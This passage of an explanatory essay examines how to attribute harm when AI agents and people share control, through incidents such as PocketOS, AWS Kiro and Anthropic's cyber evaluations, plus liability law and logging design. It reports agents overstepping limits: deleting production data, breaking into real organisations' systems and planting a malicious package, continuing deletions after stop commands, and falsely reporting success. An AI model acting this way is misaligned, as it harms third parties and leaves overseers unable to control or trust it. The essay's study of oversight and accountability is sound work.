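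The token was meant for managing web domains but could also delete data, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Several parties could have changed the outcome:

| What happened | Who could have changed it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could read a file with a token in it | PocketOS | Store the token elsewhere |
| The token allowed deletion | Railway | Limit each token to its purpose |
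| The agent chose to delete a volume | The agent, or the companies that built it | Stop and ask |
| The command took effect at once | Railway | Require confirmation |
| The backups disappeared too | Railway or PocketOS | Keep a copy somewhere else |

Changing any one of the first four would probably have saved the database, so this is an AND case with several parties. Each can truthfully say that the loss would not have happened without the others.

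The next day Crane, writing as lifeof_jer, blamed "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors", Cursor and Railway, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He stressed that PocketOS had used the best model on sale and given it explicit safety rules. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to a decision to give an AI agent access to live code. But according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”*, the company had not realised that the token allowed this. Whether that excuses PocketOS depends on what its developers should have known, a question that Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame does not settle either.

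When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote, "I violated every principle I was given." The Verge warns that some details of the story come from the chatbot. A language model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the text in its context, so the explanation is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume. Railway later helped recover the data and added safeguards, according to the AI Incident Database.

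### Amazon and "user error"

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had at least two outages after engineers let AI tools make changes on their own, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. In mid-December 2025, engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use to manage their costs. The Decoder reports that four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours and mainly affected China. The other outage involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer.

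Amazon disputes this explanation. Its spokesperson attributed the December outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. The company also called AI's involvement a coincidence because "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action". Gizmodo agrees that a person could have made the same error but points out that an agent made it.

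Amazon's argument shows that the permissions mattered, but it doesn't show that Kiro's choice was irrelevant. Kiro could not have deleted the environment with narrower permissions, and the wide permissions would also have done no harm if Kiro had chosen a more cautious repair. To show that the AI's involvement was a coincidence, Amazon would need evidence that an engineer with the same permissions and the same bug would have been about as likely to delete the environment. Amazon gave no such comparison in its replies to the press.

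It is also unclear which safeguard failed. Wang and colleagues write that AWS normally required two people to approve such changes, and that Kiro bypassed this requirement because it had inherited an engineer's elevated access. But The Decoder reports that mandatory peer review was introduced only after the incidents. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. If so, either an engineer approved the deletion or someone had changed the setting. Amazon's review of the outage is internal, so outsiders cannot check which happened.

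The "user" was Amazon's own staff. Amazon had also built the agent and managed the access controls, and it wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to the Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026). Since Amazon sells Kiro, it has a commercial reason to prefer "user error" to "AI error". Calling the incident "user error" could make the engineers what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, although Amazon's statement criticised the access controls and named no one.

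After the December outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review and staff training. These measures, like Railway's new safeguards, show what each company could have done earlier. American courts generally do not accept such measures as proof of negligence, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to adopt them.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures its hacking ability with exercises in which the model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text. Another company, Irregular, built some of these exercises. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

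In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. It described this as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which had apparently taken the real internet for part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth case and withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have relied only on "what Claude said it believed". The four cases were:

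- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded the company's user records and deleted an account.
- An internal research model lost its target when the exercise shut down automatically after 24 hours. It then broke into neighbouring systems, and stopped when it came across a real company's name.
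- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried eight times to abandon the task. A fault in Anthropic's software prevented this, and the model went on to attack someone else's machine.

Anthropic's investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the original run, without the surrounding conversation. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly reached that conclusion in its written reasoning only 1% of the time. It could evidently recognise signs that a system was real, but it kept explaining them away.

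The investigators also added something to the record of a run and let the model continue from there, a form of counterfactual replay. The table shows how often the model continued with actions outside the exercise.

| Model | What they added | Carried on without it | Carried on with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems were in scope | 100% | 10% |
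| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 69% | 0% |

(The two rates for Mythos 5 without an addition differ because the replays started from different points.)

Better evidence that the targets were real made little difference, which counts against the July explanation. Mythos 5 still published the package in the same way unless it was told unambiguously that it had reached the public internet. But clear limits on the exercise, which people had left out, made a large difference. The reminder of these limits had to be recent, since only 40% of Mythos 5's runs stopped when it came three turns earlier. People could also have told the models that they could end an impossible task without penalty. When the investigators told the research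 model this, it ended the task every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

These replays have weaknesses. A Claude model made up the replies from the outside world, and the edited records still contained the tested model's earlier misconduct, which may have encouraged more of it. Anthropic was also investigating its own products. It has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access for a separate inquiry.

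Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated. That makes the misconfiguration a but-for cause of all four, but it does not fully explain them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a British government test where the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

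### A third of the fault

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed but requires the driver to watch the road. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and drove through a junction at about 62 miles per hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck a couple standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

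McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed, so the fatal movement was largely his doing. The victims' side argued that Tesla should have built the car differently, by blocking Autopilot on roads like this one, using a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, or making the car brake for obstacles outside its lane.

Florida courts have two tests for a defective design. One is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in any reasonably foreseeable use. The other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Foreseeable misuse can therefore count against a manufacturer, and so can the way it describes a product. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* mentions a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's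 seat was "only there for legal reasons".

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the fatal crash. It decided that the design and introduction of Autopilot had helped to make the driver, McGee, inattentive, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

Business groups supporting Tesla reject this. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that Florida law judges a design by the knowledge available when the product was made. It adds that braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for imaginary dangers and cause other collisions.

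In February 2026, the judge refused to set the verdict aside, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which filed a brief in July 2026, lists the case as pending.

### From shares to payments

When several parties contribute to a harm, a court first decides whether each is liable. A party generally cannot avoid liability by showing that someone else also made a mistake, even a worse one. A jury then divides the fault. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, recommends considering how careless or deliberate each party's conduct was and how strongly it was connected to the harm, but gives no formula.

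The jury's percentages have to add up to 100%, as shares based on the Shapley value would. If the crash required both a distracted driver and a defective car, the Shapley value would assign half the responsibility to each. The jury assigned 67% to McGee, so its verdict reflects a judgement about his conduct as well as the part it played in causing the crash.

The jury valued the victims' loss at $129 million. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share, which for Tesla was $42.57 million. Many other places use *joint and several liability*, which lets victims collect the whole amount from any liable party and leaves that party to recover the others' shares. Under that rule, Tesla could have owed up to $129 million, minus whatever McGee had already paid the victims in his settlement before the trial.

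The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. This brought Tesla's total to $242.57 million, almost twice the whole loss. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The Chamber calls the punitive damages excessive because they are almost five times the compensation Tesla owes. But they are about 1.6 times the whole loss, so how excessive they look depends partly on how the jury divided the fault.

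A victim who is partly at fault usually receives less compensation. If PocketOS sued Railway or Cursor, a court might therefore ask whether PocketOS should have noticed the token. The companies' contracts might also limit what PocketOS could claim.

### What changes in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under this law, a victim has to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive makes several changes that matter for AI agents:

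- Software, including AI systems, counts as a product whether or not it comes inside a physical object.
- A manufacturer can be liable for defects that appear after the sale if they come from updates, or from continued learning, under its control.
- Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. The company can then try to disprove it.
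- Victims can claim for destroyed or corrupted data, unless they used it for professional purposes.

Under two older rules that remain, a manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink when a third party also contributed to the harm, but it can shrink if the victim was at fault. In a case like the Florida crash, victims who proved a defect could claim full compensation from the carmaker, even if the driver was mostly to blame.

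Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not help PocketOS, a company that lost business data. It might help someone who lost personal files. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and lost a folder with about 15 years of family photographs. If the new rules covered the product, such a user could claim the cost of recovering the files but would have to prove that the agent was defective. A company facing such a claim might argue that the user should have kept a backup.

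### Are these cases typical?

Well-known cases may not resemble the failures that most users experience. For a broader picture, Wang and colleagues searched two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together hold 3,754 records. Searching by product name, tag and title words gave them 950 candidates, which they checked against news reports and other sources. They kept 695 incidents in which a working AI system had failed in its dealings with people. They define an agent broadly, and in 453 of the incidents (65%) a person was involved in each of the system's contributions, as with an ordinary chatbot.

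The researchers then sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and an incident could belong to more than one. Two of the researchers independently classified the same 139 incidents. Their agreement on the kinds of failure ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

One study of 695 reported AI incidents classes the PocketOS deletion as a failure that people could see but had no time to stop. Only 60 of the incidents (9%) were of this kind. In 54 of those, the agent was working largely on its own, and these made up 22% of all incidents with such agents. Failures like the PocketOS deletion are therefore unusual overall, but less so among agents that work largely alone. The most common kind, with 261 incidents, was a system going beyond what the user had asked for. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought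 a dozen for about $31.

Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how someone has configured the agent as well as on the model. If Operator had only been able to report prices, the journalist would have received a list of prices. They infer that whoever chose the configuration is partly responsible.

This is convincing as an account of control, because whether a deletion waits for confirmation does not depend on which model requests it, but it explains less about why an agent tries to delete something. The study did not run the same model under different configurations, and most of its incidents with more independent agents are recent, so differences between the groups may partly reflect newer products. The choice of model also matters. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time,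 compared with about 30% for two newer models.

The collections also contain only what became public, and probably overrepresent severe failures, consumer products and stories from the English-language press. Reporters learned of the Amazon outage from employees. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, and the first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. If a supervisor stops an agent in time, there is usually nothing to report, so the collections leave out most cases in which shared control prevented harm.

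The search missed even some public incidents. When the researchers checked 280 records it had passed over, 23 qualified. At that rate, the two collections contain roughly 230 more qualifying incidents, although none of the 23 involved a new kind of failure.

Anthropic's second search is one of the few indications of how often serious cases occur. It covered about 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million of which showed possible signs of internet access, and found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four. But the transcripts came from one company's tests and training runs, not ordinary use. The public collections are the main source on ordinary use, and they do not record how many actions an agent took after the last human input or whether anyone had a chance to approve them.

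## What should overseers record and test to be able to attribute outcomes?

A company that runs an agent can record the details that public incident collections leave out if it sets up the record before anything goes wrong. The details it needs to record depend on how attribution can fail.

### Who caused it and who authorised it

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, distinguishes two tasks. *Causal attribution* means finding which agent caused an outcome. *Principal attribution* means finding the person or organisation that authorised the agent to act. If a manager tells a support agent to close the wrong account, the agent caused the closure and the manager authorised it.

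Causal attribution can fail in three ways:

- The record is incomplete, or its parts sit in separate systems that nobody can join up.
- The record is complete, but the decisive step is hard to find.
- There is no decisive step, because the harm came from a combination of actions that were each reasonable.

Reid and colleagues think the first two cases call for better record-keeping. That seems too hopeful for the second, since language models often identify the wrong step even with a complete log. In the third case, they attribute the harm to all the agents together. An example is the two coding agents whose changes were each correct but together left a program quoting an old price. Engineers can tell from a joint attribution that they should repair how the agents work together, but it does not settle who should pay.

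Overseers can't attribute an action to a principal when several people or programs share one account, when an agent serves several people without recording whose task it is doing, or when nobody has linked the agent to an accountable owner.

A record for shared control has to cover people's actions as well as those of programs. Even in a support call with only one AI agent, causal attribution is difficult because the customer also acts. The framework focuses on agents that deal with other agents, and treats causal attribution as trivial when there is only one agent.

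### What to write down

Each row of this table pairs a problem with the information that would help to solve it.

| Problem | What to record |
|---|---|
| Several actors use one account | An identifier for each person and each running copy of an agent |
| Someone blends, blocks or replaces a command | The chosen action, the executed action and who changed it |
| An actor works from partial or outdated information | What each actor could see, including the version of each file it read |
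| An agent uses someone else's permissions | Whose authority it used, and whether that authority was still valid |
| An agent wrongly reports success | The effect, checked in the system where it should have happened |
| A replay starts from the wrong state | A saved copy of the state, with the model version, settings and position in the random-number sequence |

An action's effect needs its own entry because the log of what the agent did can be wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people supervise an agent that uses a web browser. In one pizza order, the log showed that the agent had put three items in the shopping cart, and the person believed it, but the cart held only two.

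In *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) keep separate entries for what an agent proposed, whether it had permission, what the system sent out and what happened as a result. A remote service's reply that it has received a request is evidence of communication, but it does not prove that the service did what the agent asked. They add later evidence to the record without rewriting the earlier entries.

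Overseers should also record where shared information came from. In the AI Village, an experiment in which several agents had their own computers and a shared chat, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet then created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Reid and colleagues report that four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A record of who created the file, and on what evidence, would have distinguished it from a real list.

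A record of what an actor could see when it acted keeps reviewers from judging it by what became known later. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, has reviewers judge each action in a support conversation by the information and policy the agent had at that moment. Reviewers count only the user's own words as consent, and answer "Unsure" if the record does not settle a question. Two of the paper's authors applied these rules to ten conversations and agreed on all 60 answers. The sample is small, and outside reviewers might agree less, but the rules at least let reviewers distinguish a poor decision from a reasonable one that turned out badly.

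### One call, two logs

Suppose a customer abroad has no mobile data, and the support call ends without a repair. The company's log has four entries, all under the shared account name "support-service":

- 10:02, turned roaming on
- 10:04, sent the customer a message
- 10:06, turned roaming off
- 10:09, closed the call

It looks as though the support agent undid its own work. A fuller log of the same call tells engineers something else.

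| Time | Actor and authority | What it could see | Chosen action | Executed action and effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Support agent 7, for the customer | Account | Turn roaming on | Same; roaming is on |
| 10:04 | Support agent 7, for the customer | Account, messages | Ask the customer to turn off airplane mode | Same; the customer replies that it is off |
| 10:06 | Billing agent 3, under the company's spending limit | Bill | Turn roaming off | Same; roaming is off |
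| 10:07 | Support agent 7, for the customer | Account, messages | Turn roaming on again | None; supervisor 2 blocks it |
| 10:09 | Support agent 7, for the company | Account, messages | Close the call | Same; roaming is still off |

Each entry also links to a saved copy of the account. The two logs can answer different questions:

| Question | Short log | Full log |
|---|---|---|
| Who turned roaming off? | Apparently the support agent | The billing agent |
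| On whose authority? | Unknown | The company's, under its spending limit |
| Did the support agent try to turn it on again? | Apparently not | Yes, but a supervisor blocked it |
| Could the support agent check the phone itself? | Unknown | No, it relied on the customer |
| Was airplane mode really off? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Would data have returned with roaming on? | Unknown | Unknown |

An engineer with only the short log would probably try to fix the support agent, which had done nothing wrong. With the full log, the engineer could trace the outcome to the spending limit and the supervisor's refusal. Both may have been reasonable, so the best fix might be to let customers raise their limit during a call.

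Even the full log does not show the phone's state. A status report from the phone, sent with the customer's permission, would show whether airplane mode was off.

### Whose authority did the agent use?

Many online services use OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a program act on an account without the user's password. The program presents a *token*, a digital pass that lists what the program may do. According to *AI Identity* (2026), when companies apply the standard to agents without changes, the agent either reuses the customer's token, so that its actions look like the customer's, or holds a permanent key with far too many permissions.

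*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a separate token that a user issues to authorise an agent to do certain tasks. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes an "on-behalf-of" token that names the user in one field and the agent in another. With this token, the telephone company could tell whether the customer changed a setting or the agent changed it for them. The agent's identifier should distinguish running copies, for example "support agent 7", because a hundred copies of the same model may be working at once.

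A token shows who received authority, but the authority may have changed since. Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that negotiates for several days to buy servers. Its owner first allows it to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. To prevent this, the system should check the authority again before every important action and log the result.

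*Provable Authority* (2026) describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's permission in a signed mandate linked to the contents of the transaction. An investigator can then tell whether the customer agreed to that particular purchase or only asked the agent to go shopping. Another safeguard, described in the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), is to keep credentials with an intermediary so that the agent never holds them. An agent could still misuse a key it found elsewhere, as happened at PocketOS.

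These methods work less well when one agent passes a task to a second, which passes it to a third. *AI Identity* reports that no standard ready for everyday use lets every service along such a chain trace the authority back to a person. If the chain crosses company boundaries, the companies also have to combine their logs. Reid and colleagues suggest that each company sign its own part. The signature makes later changes detectable and commits the company to its account, but does not prove the account is true.

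### The cost of keeping records

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and the companies using their agents be ready to give investigators detailed logs of an agent's inputs and outputs. Ordinary incident reports could contain a redacted version. The paper also suggests keeping logs longer when an agent does riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions or using someone's account to shop.

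The logs may contain names, addresses and whatever else a customer mentions. Replacing names with codes reduces the risk, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points to research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data protected in this way. A company could delete the messages early and keep only the list of actions, but it would lose the evidence of what the agent told the customer to do. Harm caused by the agent's advice would then look like the customer's own doing.

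Text takes much less storage than saved states. If the messages and tool results of a call take up 200 kilobytes, a million calls fill 200 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Saving a 50-megabyte copy of the system for each call would add about 50 terabytes. Overseers could greatly reduce this by saving full copies only before irreversible actions and recording just the changes in between.

### Nine labels for a failure

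Investigators need a way to describe what they find in a record. "The agent failed" is too crude if the test itself was wrong. An October 2026 paper by Wang, He and colleagues proposes nine labels, which the table applies to a test of the support call.

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent | The agent tells the customer to change the wrong setting |
| Authority | The agent changes the account without the customer's permission |
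| Contract | A foreign network does not provide the roaming service it promised |
| World model | The test leaves out a real rule, such as the spending limit |
| Environment | The network goes down during the call |
| Substrate | A fault in the mock phone makes it show an old status |
| Evaluator | The scoring program rejects a valid repair |
| Governance | Nobody has the job of approving exceptions to a rule |
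| Human proxy | The simulated customer invents a request |

Reviewers can choose one label as the main cause and others as contributing causes, which suits shared control better than requiring a single cause. But the only label for people covers simulated ones, so reviewers would have to count a real customer who presses the wrong switch as part of the environment, along with network failures. Real customers' mistakes and misunderstandings are common, so a company should add a label for them. Wang, He and colleagues offer worked designs but no measurements, so we don't know how often two reviewers would choose the same label.

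### Testing with different partners

Before any customer uses an agent, a company can learn a lot about the agent's contribution by testing it with different partners on the same tasks.

| Test | What the result can show |
|---|---|
| The agent has all the tools and no partner | Whether it can solve the task at all |
| The partner works without the agent | How often the agent is unnecessary |
| Both work together, with a skilled partner | How well they do when the partner makes few mistakes |
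| Both work together, with an unskilled partner | How much the agent's success depends on the partner |
| Both work together, and the partner makes a planted mistake | Whether the agent notices the mistake and recovers |

The agent should get the same information in each test. Otherwise, the comparison will mix the effect of sharing control with the effect of missing information, as happened with τ²-Bench's no-user mode.

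Changing the partner can reverse a comparison between agents. Suppose agent A solves 95% of calls with a skilled simulated customer and agent B solves 90%. With an unskilled customer, A solves 50% and B solves 65%. A company that used only the skilled customer would choose A, which may be the worse choice for the people who most need help. Wang, He and colleagues propose a rule for such cases. Testers run the same comparison with at least two simulated customers who behave differently, and measure the difference Δ between the agents with each. They must report the reversal if

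sign(Δ₁) ≠ sign(Δ₂)

Here Δ₁ is +5 points and Δ₂ is −15. The rule is only a warning and does not test statistical significance. With 100 calls in each condition, A's lead of 5 points could easily be due to chance. Two simulated customers may also share unrealistic habits, so some tests should use real people.

Testers can plant mistakes so that they know the cause in advance. For example, a simulated customer could say they restarted their phone when they only turned off the screen. Testers would then see whether the agent asks for evidence, repeats the instruction or relies on the false report in its next steps. For teams of agents, Reid and colleagues suggest planting faults where one agent hands work to another, such as late replies, damaged results or contradictory tool outputs.

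Overseers can also use the runs with a planted mistake to test the log. Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the record of a finished task and measuring how accurately and quickly they can reconstruct what happened. If reviewers who don't know about the planted mistake can't find it in the log, they would probably miss a similar one after a real failure.

### When does approval give a person control?

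Many companies have a person approve an agent's important actions. Approval gives that person control only if they can see what the action will do, have the time and knowledge to judge it, and can stop it. Otherwise, it mainly shifts blame to them for outcomes they had little control over, a position Elish calls a "moral crumple zone."

Evidence on how often people catch errors is discouraging. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 employees of a large technology company supervise the browser agent. The employees could edit its plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. Together, they and the agent still made errors in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 calculations of the savings from an aquarium pass. The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, so these rates do not apply to ordinary work.

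They later had another 12 people try a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When people missed an error, they were more confident with the new display than with the old one. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

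*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) counted errors in three experiments that a person and several AI agents ran together. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by the specialised agents. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person could judge from charts whether a result made scientific sense. The person was therefore useful, but could not have been the only safeguard. If an approver catches 20% of harmful actions, the other 80% go ahead with human approval.

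Frequent requests for approval make careful checking harder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in one session. In 31, the request was uninformative. It might, for example, show a short command that runs a script but not what the script would do to the files. All the reports involve damage, so they do not show how often review prevents it.

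Reviewers also disagree about which actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect). The paper argues that sending more actions to a tired reviewer can make a system less safe, though it supports this with a model rather than an experiment on people.

Approving only the final result doesn't solve the problem. In a study of eight users, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that people dealt with an error by rereading the agent's history from the beginning. Six of the eight were unsure when to check, even though they could take over the agent's screen at any time. A stop button may also fail. In Wang and colleagues' collection of 695 incidents, one agent kept deleting a user's e-mails in bulk after repeated commands to stop.

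A company can test whether its approvers have control by planting harmful requests among the ordinary ones. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing how many approvers catch at their normal workload with how many they catch when they have enough time. If they catch 9 of 10 planted requests with enough time but 3 of 10 on a normal day, the workload is more to blame than the approvers. The company could then let software approve small, reversible actions, and pause the agent when too many requests are waiting. The log should include what the approver saw, how long they looked and whether a refusal took effect.

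### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging and human oversight for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

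A telephone company's ordinary support agent is probably not high-risk, so the company would have to choose most of these safeguards itself. For high-risk systems, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires that the system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the people who verified the results. For other high-risk systems, it does not require logs to distinguish chosen from executed actions or show what each actor could see.

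*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that ordinary system logs are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI work together. Such logs may contain every input, output and tool call without showing who was supposed to decide or whether anyone exercised oversight. The paper proposes a minimum record of the human-AI interaction.

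The oversight duty is more specific about what people must be able to do. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. These are sensible conditions for real control, but a company could provide a stop button and a warning about over-reliance and still give its overseers too many cases to check.

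Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign competent people to oversee them and keep the logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* limits the record-keeping duty to logs "under their control". When control is shared, some of the evidence may be on a customer's phone or another company's server, which this duty does not cover.
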